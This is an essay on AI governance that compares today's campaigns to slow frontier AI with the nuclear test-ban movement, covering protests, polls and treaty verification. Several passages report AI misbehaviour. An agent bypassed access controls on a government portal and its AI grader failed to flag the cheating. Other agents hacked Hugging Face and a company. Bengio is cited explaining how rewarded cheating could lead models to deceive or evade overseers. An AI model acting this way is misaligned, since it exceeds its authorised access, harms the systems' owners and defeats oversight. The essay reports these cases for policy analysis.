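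The essay concedes that politicians could use a minor AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence research. Some American officials used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which they had already wanted to do. By analogy, a minor AI catastrophe would lead to a ban only if people in several governments were already worried about superintelligence and had a plan ready.

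Discussions of warning shots in AI governance add conditions for the event itself:

- It must come early enough to leave time for a response.
- It must be vivid, sudden and worse than people expected.
- People must blame AI for it.
- They must respond by wanting less AI development, not more.

The Bravo test met most of these conditions, and Nehru soon had a proposal ready, but the treaty still took nine years. In AI, a nine-year delay could make an agreement useless. Less than eight months after a model first beat the British institute's easy network, two models had beaten its hardest one.

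People may also respond by wanting more of the technology. In October 1957, three years after Bravo, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans were alarmed, and Congress put more money into science and education to help the country catch up. Some of the reaction to AI already follows this pattern. Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, said after the Medicare breach that the country must be able to use AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do".

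Australia is nevertheless the best evidence that an incident can build support for wider limits. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach "minor" but said similar failures elsewhere could be more serious. His government then went well beyond repairing one website, proposing security standards for a model's development as well as its use, independent safety tests, compulsory reports of misbehavior and heavy penalties. These measures would apply even to companies that had nothing to do with the breach.

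Australia's plan carries less weight for three reasons. It is not yet law, and the government expects to legislate in 2027. It would regulate how companies develop and use frontier AI but would not limit how capable a model may become. And Australia has no leading AI company, so it has less to lose from strict rules than the United States or China.

Information Age also writes that the breach gave the Labor government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which suggests that some in the government already wanted it. That fits the condition in *Will there be warning shots?* that officials be ready in advance. The remark also suggests how supporters of incremental progress could answer the essay. Americans gradually learned more about fallout from a series of events (Bravo, milk readings, Pauling's petition and new test series), so the campaign did not depend on any one of them. Minor AI incidents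 could educate officials and voters in the same way and prepare them for a later, worse one.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that repetition dulls attention instead. Both effects are plausible. The Medicare breach led to a national plan even after years of reports about misbehaving models, so at least one government was still attentive. But it was the first breach of its kind in Australia, and later ones may get a smaller response.

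### Whether the visible harms share a cause with the feared one

Nuclear tests produced fallout and advanced the arms race. Governments moved the tests underground, which reduced the fallout but let the arms race continue. An AI harm less closely connected to the feared catastrophe should be even easier to address without making that catastrophe less likely.

| Case | Possible shared cause | Remedy that leaves frontier development alone |
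|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Training that rewards pleasing the user | Age limits, parental controls, crisis procedures |
| Medicare portal breach | Training that rewards finishing a task by any means | Keeping models off the live internet during tests |
| Outages of November 2026 | None shown | More careful software repairs |
| Data centers | The computers that train frontier models | Other sites, separate power plants |
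| Cyber test results | The ability itself | Better defenses, restricted access |

The Medicare breach has the closest connection to loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, has explained how such behavior could develop. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and high scores make the model more likely to repeat what it did. If the model cheats and the grader does not notice, the grader rewards the cheating. Bengio was writing about another incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but Forlini describes a case that fits his explanation. An agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of data on hospital beds, and the grader, itself an AI model, did not consistently mark the answers as wrong. If much stronger models also learn that cheating can be rewarded, they might deceive or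 evade the people in charge of them, as those who fear loss of control expect.

Whether chatbot deaths are an early sign of the larger danger from AI depends on why they happened. The states suing OpenAI say the company chose to make ChatGPT agreeable because agreeable products keep their users. If so, it could choose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see the flattery as a failure of control, because it was still a problem in August 2025, months after several notorious cases and despite attempts to correct it. If they are right, the deaths are an early sign of the larger danger. A court can hold a company liable without deciding which explanation is correct, and a settlement doesn't decide it either.

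Data centers are the one case in which voters could slow frontier AI without believing anything about superintelligence. If enough towns refused permits, because of noise or for any other reason, training would become more expensive or would be delayed. But a company can build somewhere else, and a country that restricted construction on its own would give its rival an advantage. Cyber tests, by contrast, measure an ability that a criminal or an escaped model could use directly, but they don't produce victims the public can see.

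So the AI harms that reach families mostly have narrow remedies, while the most direct evidence of catastrophic risk comes from events that have hurt few people. An event closer to fallout would both harm families and provide direct evidence of that risk. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in both the United States and China, for example, and its developer's records proved the agent was responsible, each government would have a reason to care about models built in the other country. They could still agree only on rules for testing such agents in isolation and let both sides keep building them.

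## Public pressure to slow AI in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners are already using AI incidents to argue for a pause. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (August 2026) asked the European Union to work toward a temporary halt to dangerous AI systems until developers could prove to independent evaluators that the systems were safe. It cited an AI system from Meta that had hacked a company, which it called the third such episode in a few weeks. In the United States, campaigners have relied more on warnings from people who work at AI companies.

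### Marches for a conditional pause

The protest group Stop the AI Race has only one demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier AI if all the others do the same. The group presented this demand to Google DeepMind in September 2025, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would be open to such a pause. On March 21 the group took the demand to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of protesters, while the group's online invitation lists 189 people as having gone.

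The condition answers the objection that a company that pauses alone will fall behind, much as a mutual test ban answered the objection to a one-sided halt. It also attracts people who would not join a protest against AI in general. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the next march, on July 11, because of the demand's "elegance". But the condition also lets any one company block the pause. By July the demand referred to every other major lab "in the world", so a single Chinese developer could release all the American companies from their promises by refusing.

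The July march went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* that hundreds of people took part.

### Employees who speak out

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter called for a way to slow down later, which is less than the marchers wanted.

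Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

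Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), so his warning was about future models.

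Nine days after Coxon resigned, protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen of them. One of the most widely seen warnings about AI did not bring a crowd onto the street the following week. However, a Thursday morning rally is a poor measure of public feeling, and X counts a view each time it displays a post, so a post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it.

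### The October walkout and its coalition

The nonprofit Irreplaceable began in August 2026 to turn anxiety about AI into pressure for federal laws. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable called a national walkout for October 20 to demand a freeze on AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* first listed 18 partners, including Stop the AI Race, a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen, and youth groups such as Voters of Tomorrow. Irreplaceable later added four more, including a network of student climate groups.

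Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one state college north of New York City. If each of the 50 places drew 25 to 50 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 2,500. This estimate is weak because it relies on two counts, and a few large rallies elsewhere would raise it.

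Most of the main parts of the fallout movement now have some counterpart:

| Part of the movement | Fallout | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collective statement by experts | Pauling's petition, 9,235 scientists by January 1958 | *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 company employees |
| Objections from inside | Sakharov and Kurchatov, mostly in private | Coxon and Hubinger, in public |
| National day of protest in the United States | November 1961: 60 cities, 50,000 people according to the organizers | October 2026: 50 cities and campuses, dozens of people or fewer in two press counts |
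| Main evidence | Strontium-90 in milk and bone | Insiders' warnings and AI incidents |

The AI protests are much smaller than the fallout protests. Even the *New York Times* headline that casts doubt on the 1961 figure reported 300 women in New York alone. But the comparison favors the earlier movement, which by November 1961 was more than seven years old and was responding to both superpowers having just resumed testing, while Irreplaceable was about two months old when it held its walkout.

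Independent chemists could check official strontium-90 readings, but nobody can check Hubinger's 10% estimate that way. People have to decide whether to trust him, and another expert with the same access to the models could give a much lower estimate.

The coalition's breadth is also a weakness. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about data centers' water use, and Irreplaceable's appeal mentions careers, privacy and surveillance along with the danger to human life. Politicians could satisfy many of these people with job protections or rules for data centers, without restricting frontier AI.

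Most of the walkout's partners are on the political left, but some conservative groups are also concerned about AI. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders, the protest group Pause AI, and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies. The conservative-led group Humans First also wants stronger safeguards. Its "America First" platform proposes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). These measures are meant to keep AI technology from rivals, so conservatives and progressives who agree that AI is dangerous could still disagree about whether to seek a deal with China.

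### What Americans say about slowing AI

Campaigners can draw on support from far more people than have joined them. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Of these, 64% described the speed of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

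The poll took place less than three weeks after Coxon's resignation, while company leaders were also calling for a slowdown, so some of the worry may fade. An earlier poll found less worry. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published on September 16, reports that half of the voters surveyed said AI was moving too fast. The two results don't show that worry rose, because voters differ from adults in general and the questions may have differed too.

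People can also say that AI is moving too fast without agreeing to any particular law or accepting any disadvantage. The Politico Poll that month raised one possible disadvantage, falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

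Respondents to the AP-NORC poll also rated the importance of several possible priorities for AI policy, including competition with China. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider this competition important. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage, and that view therefore has more support in his own party than in the country as a whole.

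These answers are compatible, because respondents could call as many goals important as they liked. Someone could want human control above all and still refuse to let China take the lead. The questions also left out a limit on both sides, which the test ban's supporters eventually won. In the mid-1950s few Americans wanted their country to stop testing alone, but most accepted a halt by everyone. An AI limit that China also observed could have much more support than slowing down at the risk of falling behind. But Americans' distrust of China could keep that support low if they expected China to cheat.

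None of these figures measures how much AI matters to voters compared with prices, crime or health care. The AP-NORC question about priorities compared only goals within AI policy, so it cannot show whether AI would change anyone's vote. In 1959 hardly any Americans named nuclear testing as the country's most important problem, even though a mutual ban had wide support.

Some signs suggest that politicians take the issue seriously. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centers became prominent in major races before the November 2026 elections. The group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Such a threat works only if enough people will change their votes, and many do not know which party to switch to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted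 the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

Some worried people also feel there is nothing useful they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Mothers who worried about fallout could at least boycott fresh milk.

### Why campaigners cite the nuclear freeze

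Today's campaigners usually model their efforts on the 1980s rather than 1963. In *Freeze AI!* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely urges them to study the nuclear freeze movement, which began with a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student. In 1980 she called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

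Lovely argues that the freeze proposal succeeded with the public because it was simple and applied to both sides. Forsberg had observed that most people avoid campaigns about a single weapon, which involve technical arguments and one-sided measures. In 1980, activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. Ronald Reagan carried those districts in the presidential election, and 59% of voters there approved the freeze. Later ballot measures passed almost everywhere and covered about a third of the American electorate. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. The coalition included unions, retired admirals, advocates of balanced budgets and religious groups such as the Catholic bishops. A historian Lovely cites considers the religious groups the most important.

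The freeze campaign is a closer precedent for the AI campaign than the test ban in two ways. Forsberg wanted to stop the arms race, whereas the 1963 treaty stopped the fallout and let weapons development continue. People who fear superintelligence want to stop its development, so a treaty like the 1963 one would disappoint them. The freeze campaign also won support without a harm like strontium-90 in milk, because Reagan's military policy and his officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war had frightened people enough.

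At the end of November 2026, an anti-AI group launched a campaign to freeze AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement. Rothman (2026) responded in the conservative magazine *National Review* with *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. He called such campaigners the "most dogmatic opponents" of AI and repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

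Critics of a nuclear freeze in the 1980s argued that it would preserve the Soviet Union's advantages in some weapons and leave it little reason to accept cuts. An AI freeze would instead preserve American companies' lead, which makes the objection less persuasive in Washington and more persuasive in Beijing.

The freeze campaign is weaker evidence for the power of public pressure than campaigners sometimes claim. Irreplaceable tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments never adopted the freeze. They agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, five and a half years after the march, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 contributed greatly to that agreement. The freeze is a good model for building a large movement quickly. The 1963 treaty is a better precedent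 for rivals agreeing to limit, even partially, the activity people were protesting against.

### Estimates of what protest achieves

A researcher who had also taken part in several AI protests tried to put numbers on such claims. The method was to study six cases in which governments or scientists held back a technology, spend a few hours reading about each, and estimate how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome:

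influence = chance of the outcome with protests − chance without them

An early version of the definition assumed that the outcome was certain once the protests took place. A reader pointed out that something that happened may still have been unlikely, and the researcher revised the definition. If, for example, the 1963 treaty had a 50% chance with the protests and a 20% chance without them, their influence would be 30 percentage points, but the early definition would have made it 80.

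| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, an experiment in cooling the earth artificially | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar cooling experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
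| National bans on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| International treaties after Reagan's change of policy | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons plans, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These numbers are one person's judgments from the reading, made without a formula. Another historian could choose quite different ranges for the same events. In every case someone did hold back, so the cases cannot show how often protests fail.

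The pattern in these estimates is more useful than any single figure. Two cases have separate estimates for a national decision and an international one, and in both the international estimate is lower. Protest supposedly added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance that Reagan would change his policy, but only 5 to 15 to the chance of the treaties that followed. We would expect this if protesters can influence their own government but have little influence over the other country's, and it matches the slow progress of the test ban talks after 1958.

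Critics of the study replied that companies will spend far more to protect AI, and that governments had not considered the other technologies as important to competition. The researcher disagreed in part, noting that some of Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control on security grounds and that Swedish politicians had considered the bomb vital. But the researcher was pessimistic about a pause because few powerful people supported one at the time. Since then, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, and some company leaders now want a slower pace.

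### Companies as targets and as allies

Campaigners in principle have more ways to put pressure on AI companies than they had on the governments that tested nuclear weapons. AI companies sell a product that more than a billion people use, and those users can cancel their subscriptions, whereas nobody was a customer of the Atomic Energy Commission. AI researchers can also take their skills elsewhere. Weapons scientists worked under secrecy laws, and Sakharov had to make his case to Khrushchev in a private note, while Coxon could make his publicly on the day he resigned.

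But users also have something to lose. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher quoted in the Associated Press story, wants much stricter regulation and worries about AI's effects on children, yet regularly uses it to prepare assignments. Her position is consistent, because a freeze on new models would let her keep the tools she has. Companies could still tell people like her that a freeze would deny them better tools or new medicines, whereas supporters of nuclear testing could promise the public little except security.

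The other difference is that AI company leaders admit the danger. Strauss and Teller insisted that fallout was nearly harmless, and campaigners spent years disputing this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable included both statements in its appeal for the walkout. At the March protest Michael Trazzi, an organizer, also told Campbell that "it's the lab CEOs themselves" who say the risk is real.

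Because campaigners are repeating what the developers themselves say, they do not have to show that they understand the technology better than the developers do, and officials can hardly dismiss them as cranks. They can also hold a leader to a public statement, which is the point of asking every chief executive for a conditional promise.

The same statements make other people suspicious. A leader who calls a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Strict rules could be easier for large companies to meet than for new competitors, and a slowdown could protect whoever is ahead. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has long campaigned against AI surveillance, makes this objection in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that the public cannot trust "these self-interested billionaires" and that new laws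 should not entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Self-interest is a reason to examine a proposal closely, but it does not make the warning false. Some of the people giving the warning also have less to gain from it. Coxon gave up his job, and employees who sign a letter asking to slow development risk annoying their employers. A sales strategy would be a more plausible explanation if the warnings came only from chief executives.

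Greer accepts that the danger is real but objects to letting companies write the rules. Suspicion of the companies therefore need not stop people from wanting limits, but it could divide them over a particular proposal. Norman Cousins could campaign for Senate approval of the test ban without worrying that its terms would help his opponents sell more bombs. A campaigner who supports a limit proposed by Anthropic or OpenAI has to consider whether it would slow those companies down or mainly protect them from competitors.

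## Whether pressure could produce a limit that the United States and China both accept

A limit that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted would not bind Chinese companies, which American protesters cannot influence directly. The American and Chinese governments would have to give up some activity whose loss both could accept, and each would have to be able to see that the other had stopped. Atmospheric nuclear tests met both conditions in 1963, because they spread detectable debris and the nuclear powers could largely replace them with underground tests.

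### Which AI activity could play the part of the atmospheric test

Large data centers are hard to hide. One that uses a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But a photograph does not show whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a limit on data centers would restrict ordinary services too.

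Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, where inspectors could count them. Hatz found that several proposals treat chips the way nuclear arms control treats bomb fuel, as the scarce ingredient to control. But chips are small, so a government could hide a stock of them much more easily than a reactor.

Training runs are closer to what people fear, because they produce the new models. They cause no tremor and leave no debris, and they may not even need a large site. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The number of chips needed to finish a run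 of 10²⁶ operations in three months, or 7.8 million seconds, is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

With cooling, these chips would use roughly 45 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the power of a gigawatt site.

Anyone can observe a public release. A ban on releases would cost companies the revenue from new models, but they could still develop and use those models in private.

| Activity | What a rival can see without inspectors | What a limit would cost | What could continue |
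|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Construction, power lines, cooling | Commercial services as well as training | Training at smaller or existing sites |
| Chip stocks | Some sales and factory output | Growth in nearly all uses of advanced AI | Better methods on the permitted chips |
| Large training runs | Almost nothing | Slower progress in new models | Smaller runs, more training of old models |
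| Public release | Nearly everything | Revenue from new models | Development and use inside companies |

### What nuclear inspections suggest about checking chips

A limit on training would therefore need inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments have checked compliance with promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on existing weapons, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Some earlier systems were much worse. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system.

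An AI agreement would also have to deal with both declared and secret sites. Baker builds on a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and check them against the developer's record.
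4. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Random sampling would work much better for large training runs than it would have for underground tests, because a large run uses so many chips. If inspectors checked one declared chip in 10,000, they would have about a 96% chance of examining at least one of the 32,000 chips in a forbidden run (1 − 0.9999³²⁰⁰⁰). The three inspections Moscow offered in 1960 would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of reaching any of ten tests hidden among 100 tremors. But the 96% figure assumes that the country has declared the chips, that nobody has tampered with them, and that one snapshot is enough to expose the run.

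Khrushchev refused inspections because he feared spying, and AI companies also have secrets to protect. Baker proposes developing methods that show whether a training run obeyed the rules without revealing the model or its data. Washington and Moscow eventually accepted a greater intrusion when they told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Baker also recommends starting with a limited verification system that governments can quickly extend once they have the political will.

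American companies have taken a small step in this direction. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could give Americans more confidence in the companies, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on their findings.

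China's own chips are another obstacle. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Shavit's scheme would require a trustworthy snapshot mechanism in both countries' chips. Every chip sold without one adds to the number inspectors would have to check another way.

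In 2025, some researchers proposed a stronger arrangement in which the countries would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding them. Finke (2026) describes this idea in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* but does not assume that governments would adopt it. Without such an arrangement, a country that broke an agreement would mainly risk its reputation.

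### Why a threshold is hard to set

Monitoring only the largest groups of chips is safe only if smaller groups cannot produce a dangerous model. Kaplan's figure casts doubt on that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure covers every stage of training and suggested that unmonitored groups of chips might already be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan had written about most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

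The computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would after one year allow a model that had previously required 6 × 10²⁶, and after two years one that had required 3.6 × 10²⁷. To keep models at the same level, the governments would have to cut the cap by five-sixths every year, and smaller training runs are easier to hide. The threshold for underground tests that American negotiators proposed in 1960 did not have this problem, because the power of a 20-kiloton explosion does not change over time.

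OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers to measure the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. For N words:

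loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Lower perplexity is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) states that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but has three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. In the same report, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit set between their losses would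 have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this gap for models that anyone can download. Ability rose about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best downloadable models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

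Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss gets worse but the model barely does. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data.

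The third objection is that capping pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still support a cap on perplexity. They argue that it would gain some time and that the companies could improve the rule later. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more closely than perplexity does, but a rival government could not measure any of them from outside. A government choosing a threshold therefore has to trade accuracy against ease of checking.

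### How an agreement would end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how they can withdraw from it. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single country can withdraw.

Finke recommends keeping a cap on training computation in place for a fixed initial period, while a new international organization decides what developers must show before the cap could rise. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with three months under the 1963 treaty. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. The notice period would give the other members some time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

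A fixed end date also lets developers spend the period of the cap preparing for a much larger training run once it expires. American scientists concluded in 1961 that Soviet laboratories had prepared in much the same way during the moratorium on nuclear tests.

### A ban on releasing stronger models

The closest AI equivalent of a ban on atmospheric tests would be an agreement between the two governments that no company could sell or give the public a model above a certain level of ability. Each government could check the other's compliance by opening accounts with the other country's AI companies or downloading their models.

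Under the ban, some visible harms would probably grow more slowly, because criminals could not use the newest models and companies could not offer them to teenagers. But models already on sale would remain available, including those that families blame for deaths. The 1963 treaty similarly prevented new fallout but left strontium-90 in the soil.

A release ban would not have prevented the Medicare portal breach, because the OpenAI agent that broke in was an internal model. Companies could also keep using private models to build stronger ones. Larsen and colleagues point out that capabilities build up while deployment is delayed, so the public would face a sudden jump when the ban ended. During the ban, outside researchers and customers, who now discover many of a model's faults, would have no access to the most capable systems. Similarly, underground nuclear tests were harder for outsiders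 to study than atmospheric ones.

The comparison with underground tests is too pessimistic because a long ban on new products would make frontier AI development harder to finance. Governments paid for those tests from their military budgets, whereas AI companies depend on customers and on investors who expect the number of customers to grow. Companies might avoid this problem by selling what their private models produce, such as software or drug designs, without selling access to the models. Governments might also pay for the work themselves.

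The comparison makes a release ban look safer than it would be. A contained underground explosion stays underground, but an AI agent with internet access can damage other people's computers from inside a company, and thieves can copy a model. A release ban would therefore need rules for security and internal use, and a rival could not check compliance with those rules by opening an account with the company.

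A limit would also hurt the two countries in different ways. American companies would stop earning money from their newest models but could keep their lead in private. Chinese companies, which make the best downloadable models, would lose a way to win users abroad. Khrushchev accepted a similar disadvantage in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in underground testing, but he knew roughly how far behind the Soviet Union was. Beijing could not easily tell how strong the private American models were.

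### What companies and governments propose

Amodei opposes a general pause but wants laws to slow development. The laws would require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build stronger successors without human involvement.

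Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay is evidence that a company will accept some sacrifice, though six weeks is a short time even in AI.

Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Beijing may see this as a request to help preserve the American lead. The two policies can be compatible, since Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed the 1963 treaty. But the controls give China another reason to doubt American motives.

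In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides whether the safeguards are good enough, but it is hard to answer if each company decides for itself.

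Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is an argument for stronger outside regulation. An international limit would have to overcome the same suspicion in China, because a rule that protects Anthropic from smaller American competitors could also protect it from Chinese ones.

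The office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" among governments. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and disclosure could make later verification easier. But none of these four subjects is a limit on how capable a model may become.

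### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met three times between May and November 2026. The White House said that at their September meeting in Washington they agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

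The AI channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, a few weeks before the test ban. Both let governments talk in an emergency without giving up any weapon or technology. The hotline was useful, but it did not cause the treaty, so the channel is only weak evidence that a limit will follow.

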